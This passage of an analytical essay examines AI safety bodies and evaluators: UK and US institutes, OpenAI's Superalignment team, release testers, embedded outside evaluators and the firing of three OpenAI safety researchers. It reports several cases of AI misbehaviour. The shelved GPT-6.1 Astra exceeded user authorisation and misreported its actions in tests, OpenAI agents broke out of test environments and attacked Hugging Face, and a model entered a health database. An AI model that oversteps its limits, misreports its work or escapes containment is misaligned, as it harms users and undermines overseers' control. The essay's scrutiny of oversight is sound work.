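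| How it shows its worth | Models tested and reports published | Models tested, but no public reports since mid-2026 | Launches delayed, changed or cancelled |
| What could end it | Companies withdraw access, or ministers lose interest | Security agencies take over its work | Executives stop waiting for its results |

### The UK AI Security Institute

A Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Labour government elected the next year kept it. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and no Act of Parliament created it. DSIT's annual report (2026) lists two functionally independent parts of the department, a science office and an advisory council, and the institute isn't one of them. Ministers can presumably change its priorities without asking Parliament.

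By March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, signed access agreements with the major developers, published its first report on trends in AI and grown to over 100 technical staff. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counts this work towards an aim it calls "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that aim is the percentage of adults who say they have recently encountered harmful content or behaviour online. The institute could do excellent work on reducing the risk from biological weapons without changing that percentage. Units that prevent rare harms usually face this difficulty.

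The institute knows its budget several years ahead. DSIT's research plans allocate it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy as much as about £56.5 million would in 2026/27. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread evenly over the three full years left in the plan, that would raise the budget to £100 million a year.

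The extra money followed several frightening months in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP. A unit that guards against rare harms can ask for money much more easily after a widely seen near miss. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also makes an economic argument, claiming that the security measures will give investors confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had asked for a larger budget for the institute, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

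The same Budget also included £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) notes, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. These new bodies may become useful allies of the institute, but they may also hire the same few specialists and, when budgets are tighter, give a finance minister a reason to ask why the country needs all of them.

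Some of the companies whose models the institute tests also help to fund its work. In February 2026, DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI, and an unspecified amount from Microsoft, for the institute's Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the project's £27 million. The money supports some 60 projects rather than the salaries of the people who test OpenAI's models, so the institute isn't in the position of the Gujarat auditors, whom the factories paid directly. Still, the funding gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

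Control over access to unreleased models probably gives the companies more influence than their grants do. If a company stopped sharing these models, the institute could test only what the public can already use. The companies also need the institute, though less, because its testers have expertise and government contacts that most companies lack.

### What "security" changed in Britain

In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It presented the change as part of its plan for economic growth. The institute also set up a joint team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

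The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, objected to the removal of bias from the remit. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the renamed institute, replied in effect that security had been its focus from the start. Both had a point. The best-known work of Hogarth's institute already concerned dangerous capabilities, and it continued to test models for them. But people wrongly refused a loan or a job by a biased system could no longer expect it to look into the problem, and the government did not give the task to another unit of similar strength.

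### CAISI's changes of name and remit

The US institute also began in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. Its mandate came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika (2025) reports that NIST sent the institute's outside research partners new terms in March 2025, before the institute's name changed. NIST left out "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", along with work on tracing and labelling AI-generated content, and asked partners to reduce "ideological bias" and strengthen America's competitive position. One researcher complained anonymously that the administration did not value safety or fairness. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit research group EleutherAI,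 thought somebody had to rewrite the plan for the institute to survive under the new administration. The ethics officers who stopped using the word "ethics" did so for much the same reason.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a Commerce Department statement, he argued that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government. Its other new tasks included looking for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome regulation abroad, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

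Tests for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons continued after the change because they count as security. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. It already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This access is valuable because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be capable of explaining it, and someone who steals the model or a clever user might get past the refusal. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the UK institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

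CAISI also does work for other parts of the government. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes an arrangement to help federal agencies choose tests, interpret the results and try out AI tools in their own offices. This work should win CAISI defenders in many agencies, but it also exposes CAISI to other agencies' agendas. The General Services Administration, its partner in this project, had drafted contract terms that would let the government test AI products for "unsolicited ideological content", and it did not answer FedScoop's questions about what the evaluations would cover.

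### More money and less freedom

For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for its AI work and allowed it to spend "up to" $10 million of that on expanding its efforts through CAISI, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The sum for CAISI therefore has no guaranteed minimum. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. AP calls the center "tiny" but doesn't say how many staff it has.

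Many influential people wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to have more resources. At a hearing in January 2026, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte asked Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about this, and Kratsios agreed that CAISI could benefit from more (FedScoop (2026)). Obernolte thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In April, members of the House signed *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which urged their colleagues to fund NIST's AI work in full.

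The administration then asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's budget by 28%, from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects added by individual members of Congress. The House proposed a smaller cut of about 13%. CAISI would become a larger part of a smaller NIST, and NIST's laboratories might be unhappy about its growth.

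CAISI was losing control of its work even as its budget prospects improved. In April the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. Some officials attributed this to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI and security. The White House also told it to remove the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. These details come from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. A copy of the announcement remains on a commercial press-release service.

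The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST filled in. In August members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped. By November, a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, two former officials told AP. CAISI also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* explains.

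There are reasonable grounds for some of this. A public report on how a model can help hackers may itself be useful to them, and the officials behind the executive order wanted security to count for more in evaluations. Some people told AP that placing CAISI closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has yet shown that this has happened, but it would be hard for an outsider to tell without public reports.

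Responsibility for a research unit's findings is harder to trace when its reporting line is informal. If the Commerce Department openly moved CAISI to the White House, Congress could learn who approves its findings. Under the reported arrangement, staff officially work for a civilian agency but also have to guess what officials in another office want.

OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, is one of CAISI's best-known defenders. It publicly called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and discussed its importance with administration officials. OpenAI may well believe in careful testing. It may also prefer familiar scientists in a civilian agency to security officials who might delay a launch. OpenAI could lobby for CAISI and Congress could fund it, but neither could make the White House let CAISI publish.

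Several members of Congress want to give CAISI a basis in law. According to an unofficial summary in Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill would create a similar center within NIST, keep most of its testing voluntary and require audits. A House discussion draft would authorise funding for three years (Tech Jacks Solutions (2026)), but Congress would still have to pass a separate law each year to provide the money. The Pentagon's testing office lost more than half of its staff despite having a far stronger statute than either proposal appears to offer. However, that statute guaranteed that the office's annual report reached Congress, and a similar clause would address what went wrong at CAISI more directly than a bigger budget would.

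### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would try to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to use over the four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

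OpenAI promised the team a fixed amount of computing power, equal to 20% of its total at the time. If that total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI did not publish a schedule for delivering the computing power or name anyone outside the team who could insist on it.

In November 2023 Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to giving it the promised amount. OpenAI said it was integrating the work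 more deeply across its research.

OpenAI's position has some merit, since safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may have more effect on it than a separate team. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments on whether a weak model could usefully supervise a stronger one, as people might one day have to do. But nobody needed those results to launch a product. When the team lost its most senior sponsor, it still had a famous promise, but no colleagues who needed its help to continue their own work.

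### Ethics workers and product launches

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had already described a similar weakness. For the paper, Sanna Ali and three colleagues, one of them at Google, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and online events. They had approached more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or privacy concerns.

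Most ethics workers found their colleagues friendly, and engineers said they were happy to help. But when a recommendation might delay a launch, the ethics teams had neither the authority nor the resources to insist on it. Ali and her colleagues call this decoupling. Individual workers tried to use persuasion instead, and those from marginalised backgrounds ran the greatest personal risk. The paper also cites a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% of whom had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

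The interviews took place before companies had built many of their current systems for testing models, so conditions may have improved since. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in the industry. They found that awareness had grown, the work had become more professional and routine, and toolkits and guidelines had spread. But practitioners still often lacked training and support from their organisations. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, with only two controlled experiments, and the search ended in August 2025.

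*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four organisations and reaches a gloomier conclusion. All four had public commitments to responsible AI and formal structures to oversee it, and none openly dismissed the principles. Yet the people responsible for ethics had much less power to change strategic decisions under pressure than their visibility suggested. Four cases are too few to show how common this is, but the pattern closely resembles the one Ali and her colleagues found three years earlier.

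### The teams that test models before release

A company can't finish its own launch procedure without its release testers, which wasn't true of most ethics workers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published policies in which they promise to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The testers compare the results with thresholds in the policy, and the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

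The companies usually publish the results in a system card, which describes the model, the tests and any remaining risks (Google calls it a model card). Customers and journalists expect one. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't specify how many testers a company must employ or how long they must have, so a company could comply with a small, hurried team.

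The testers don't make the final decision on a launch. Under the companies' 2025 policies, OpenAI's leaders could accept or reject recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Google DeepMind left the decision to internal governance bodies. The testers' power therefore depends on whether an executive is willing to postpone a launch because of the test results.

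Their role in the launch also ties them to its deadline. Testers can't finish until they have something close to the final model, and by then the company may have already scheduled the launch. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with members of red teams, who attack their own company's AI products to find weaknesses. Companies often treated this work as a last check before release. One interviewee described the pressure that followed when a product failed to meet the standards of Apple's App Store, and the running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Another had the narrower job of making sure that a chatbot did not use banned words, which a team can do perfectly while missing more serious faults.

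A short deadline makes rare faults particularly easy to miss. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts at a task, and that testers have time to run and examine 500 attempts. Their chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

With time for 3,000 attempts, the chance would be about 95%. Both teams could truthfully write in a system card that they had tested for the behaviour, so a reader needs to know the number of attempts to tell the two tests apart.

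In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess some new models, compared with months in earlier years. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. That is plausible, and automation would help with the 3,000 attempts, but people still have to think of the dangerous tasks to test.

Publication can also come late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, but people were already using it, and a late card is much less useful to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

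### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had intended to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, to handle complicated tasks with less human help.

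*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes two main problems that internal tests had found. The model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without checking first, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. The two problems are worse together, because a user who can't trust the model's report may never discover that it exceeded its instructions. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that safety always involved a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

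This is the best public example so far of an in-house finding that stopped a launch. It meets two of the three tests for a log of changed decisions, because we know what managers had planned and what they did instead. We know much less about what the testers told them. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original report did not say which evaluations.

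Press accounts also leave unclear several facts that would help an outsider judge how much power the testers had: whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the results, whether the testers recommended cancellation or only reported a problem, who made the final decision, and whether anyone argued for going ahead. The testers have real power if they said no and a reluctant chief executive gave way. But if he already wanted a reason to wait, the announcement is little evidence of what happens when he wants to go ahead.

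He may have wanted one. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another of its models had got into an Australian health database. The week before, OpenAI had said it would temporarily halt some training of its top models, and Altman had backed calls for the industry to slow down. Launching a model known to exceed its instructions would have been especially embarrassing that month. OpenAI could also still sell the previous model, so shelving its successor presumably cost less than losing a flagship would have.

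The finding is still useful, because without the tests OpenAI might have launched the model and learned about both problems from its customers. The testers can also cite the cancellation as a precedent the next time a product team asks them to hurry.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI chose the tests and the standard, and it could have released the model if it had weighed the trade-off differently. CAISI was the government unit best placed to offer a second opinion, but by then it had stopped publishing its findings.

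## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

When CAISI stopped publishing its assessments, people outside the AI companies lost one of their few independent sources of information about unreleased models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to offer another by agreeing to let staff from outside organisations work in their offices, use some of their internal systems and report what they found. Most people call these organisations embedded evaluators, though OpenAI calls them "embedded assessors".

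An embedded evaluator has its own management, so the AI company can't dismiss its staff or freeze its hiring as it could with an in-house team. But the company still controls the models, the records and some of what the evaluator may publish. Their agreement therefore has to serve the same purpose as a research unit's charter.

### From finished models to work in progress

Outside testing began before these agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it as a way to check the company's own safety claims and guard against blind spots. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

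Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model is too late. Apollo studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. It points out that a model could do serious harm inside a company long before the public can use it, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and nobody can learn that from the finished model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal test, supports the argument.

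OpenAI asked two staff members from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate. It gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Because they had only six days, the three researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had much worse judgement than human researchers, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts.

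On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight, AFP reported.

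At the end of the month, the White House accord on "super intelligence" made independent evaluation one of its four safety measures. The accord was voluntary and a page long, and it didn't specify how to carry out the evaluations, so the companies and the evaluators had to work that out between them.

### Seven agreements

In September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. In October it added METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. It was also in talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo; METR; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

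| Evaluator | Payment and size | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic pays, as part of a five-year programme | Tests of models, including attempts to make them misbehave; access still under discussion in October | Terms still under discussion in October |
| METR at Anthropic | METR uses its own money; six staff | Near-employee access, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
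| SecureBio at Anthropic | A second review, after a pilot on the previous risk report | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI pays; six staff for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control; agreed models, periods and questions only | Two reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential evidence |
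| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI pays | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits | Misbehaviour in one large training run, with a second assessment under discussion | Public, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits; six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests | Public, except for results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

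Reuters reports that Anthropic is sorting its agreements into three levels of access. SecureBio starts at the lowest level, where an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish. At the middle level, an evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact some details, but the evaluator can publicly object to the redactions. METR has the highest level, with similar publication rights and employee-like access.

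Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review, which follows a pilot review of the previous risk report. It argues that new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship. This is reasonable, since a newcomer could easily misread an internal document. But an evaluator that hopes for more access and freedom has a reason to make its early reports agreeable to Anthropic, which can also refuse to approve them during that period.

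### Payment and other business

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their joint effort over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments. It apparently accepts that paying directly is a poor long-term arrangement.

Accenture has more to lose than the evaluation fee, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If Faculty, which Accenture owns, wrote a damaging report about Claude, it could hurt sales of a product that Accenture helps other businesses use. Marc Warner, who heads Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. His team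 may be scrupulous, but outsiders would find it easier to trust evaluators whose parent company had no other business with Anthropic.

Apollo and Goodfire are paid for their work at OpenAI, while METR and Transluce are not, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's, because it will use its own software to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct unwanted behaviour during training. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but it is closer to service work than to oversight, and OpenAI could reasonably have announced it separately.

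Apollo's fee poses a smaller problem, because Apollo will publish its conclusions and the conditions under which it worked. But an evaluator on a four-month contract has a reason to want another one. The polluting factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors, and false reports fell sharply under rules that no longer let the factories do either.

### Setting the questions

Apollo Research has agreed with OpenAI to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine human control, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims.

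Unlike a vague promise of responsible development, a specific claim can turn out to be false. But somebody has to choose the claims, and a team that spends four months on four questions may never notice a problem that nobody thought to write down.

METR's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, covers a single run of reinforcement learning, OpenAI's largest so far. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model improves by receiving rewards for successful attempts. Within this run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitoring have missed. In October, METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive".

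Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses after training to look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent findings for both the company and the public. The follow-up planned for early 2027 may reveal more, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results influence its decisions to release models. That would help to clarify how much say testers have, which press reports about GPT-6.1 Astra left unclear.

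Under any agreement, the tests can only be as good as the science behind them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much about a model outside the settings in which researchers tested it. Evaluators who watch a model during training and internal use can at least study it in more settings.

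### Talking to employees

Embedded evaluators need employees to talk to them, just as Kent's researchers needed their colleague at the council. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said of interviewing employees, "They tell you what you're missing" (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with that person. Von Arx said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

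The choice of interviewees can greatly affect what evaluators learn. Suppose 200 people worked on a training run and ten of them know about a serious fault. If evaluators interview 20 people chosen at random, they have about a 66% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company chooses the 20, the chance could be anything from zero to 100%. A manager could bring it close to zero without lying, by picking the colleagues who seem most pleased with the project. Evaluators could reduce the problem by choosing even a few of the interviewees themselves.

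Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If an engineer says that her team skipped a test, for example, Apollo might check the test records. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from office gossip, but readers may learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something without learning what it was.

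### The dispute over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

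Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It also said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

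The companies have good reasons to worry about secrets. Weeks before the talks became public, police had arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. An evaluator that works in several companies could also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another by asking an unusually well-informed question. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded in one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would presumably need separate teams. Another measure would have employees watch the evaluators work, which would protect documents but make it harder for anyone to speak frankly.

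Some company secrets are also evidence about safety. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions a press report that OpenAI's Astra model used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. A company would want to keep such a design from its competitors, but an evaluator would want to warn the public that people had become less able to check the model's reasoning. METR's otherwise broad access at Anthropic excluded model architecture, which could matter for the same reason.

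The agreements deal with this conflict mainly by letting evaluators describe what is missing. METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

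Readers who learn that evidence is missing can trust the report less, but they still can't check it. At OpenAI, a board committee on safety and security will see the full reports and can speak to the evaluators directly. If it does speak to them, the directors will have better evidence than the public, and a manager who suppressed a finding without good reason would risk having to explain the decision to them.

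### METR's money

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose other work was theoretical. The team tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and became independent at the end of 2023.

METR received $13.6 million in 2024 and has since secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. But METR can clearly afford to work without fees, as its *Featured Research* page says it does. The page also says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access to their models and the tokens needed to use them.

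Some critics doubt that METR is as independent as this suggests. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have pointed to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That answers only part of the criticism, because it doesn't rule out friendships or money from investors who aren't executives.

A complete ban on such ties would exclude many of the few people who know how to evaluate the most advanced models, because they learned to do it at AI companies or alongside people who now work there. It is more practical to require evaluators to disclose their ties and to keep them out of assessments in which they have a close interest. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

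### Dependence on access

METR's reviews of Anthropic are a better test of METR's independence than its list of donors. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks from its models, covering Anthropic's argument about the danger of a catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automated research and development (METR, 2026). METR found the argument inadequately supported.

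METR wrote a second review that took into account the changes Anthropic planned. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them, so readers could see what METR had thought before the company responded. METR also promised another review if the final wording of Anthropic's report gave it reason to change its opinion.

About five months later Anthropic gave METR broader access than any of its other evaluators. The relationship survived the criticism, which is some evidence against the suspicion that METR has to please Anthropic. But this is a single case, and the criticism was fairly mild. METR had criticised the support for an argument, which a company can accept more easily than a finding that it should withdraw a model. Anthropic had also disclosed security incidents of its own in the meantime and needed an evaluator the public would respect.

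Even in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR depended on what Anthropic chose to show it. According to the review, Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how its staff used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

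The investigation at OpenAI gives more direct evidence that access can influence an unpaid evaluator. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually received and said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, apart from confidential information that OpenAI redacted. But they also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

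METR and Redwood admitted that they softened some of their decisions because they and other evaluators would need companies to give them access again. It was honest of them to say so, and few evaluators would have. The admission doesn't mean that they hid anything, and a gentler tone may have been justified if it made future investigations possible. Still, they softened those decisions even though nobody had paid or threatened them. In Emerson's terms, refusing a company's money removes one form of dependence but leaves the other as strong as before, because an evaluator can't get the company's internal records anywhere else.

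METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 also shows how informal these arrangements can be. METR was unpaid and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit it first. The Pentagon testing office's procedure for comments on drafts seems safer, because the office's Director decides what to change.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

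OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted in AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside the company's procedures. A week later, its research leaders added that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described in public. They said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that they had supported the researchers' work and encouraged their criticism. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, gives no details of the breach because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

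The researchers give a different account in an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees and in social media posts, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter says that Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

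The Wall Street Journal later reported, according to Free Press Journal, that OpenAI suspected the three of telling Ryan Greenblatt, who had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, about the internal design of its models, sometimes through disappearing messages. It also reported that OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. The three deny breaking any rules and say they wanted more open collaboration between AI researchers.

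An outsider can't settle this from the published statements. If the researchers passed on design secrets without permission, many companies would have dismissed them. If they only told an invited investigator what he needed to know, OpenAI punished them for helping an investigation it had asked for. OpenAI and the researchers may also have sincerely disagreed about what the researchers were allowed to tell him, because the rules for talking to outside investigators were new.

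Whatever the reason, other employees now know that contact with an outside evaluator can form part of a case for dismissal. They will probably be more careful, and some will say nothing. A company that wants its staff to help evaluators should write down what employees may discuss and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. In its October proposal, METR asked for private interviews with staff, which would protect employees better than conversations the company must be told about in advance.

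### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

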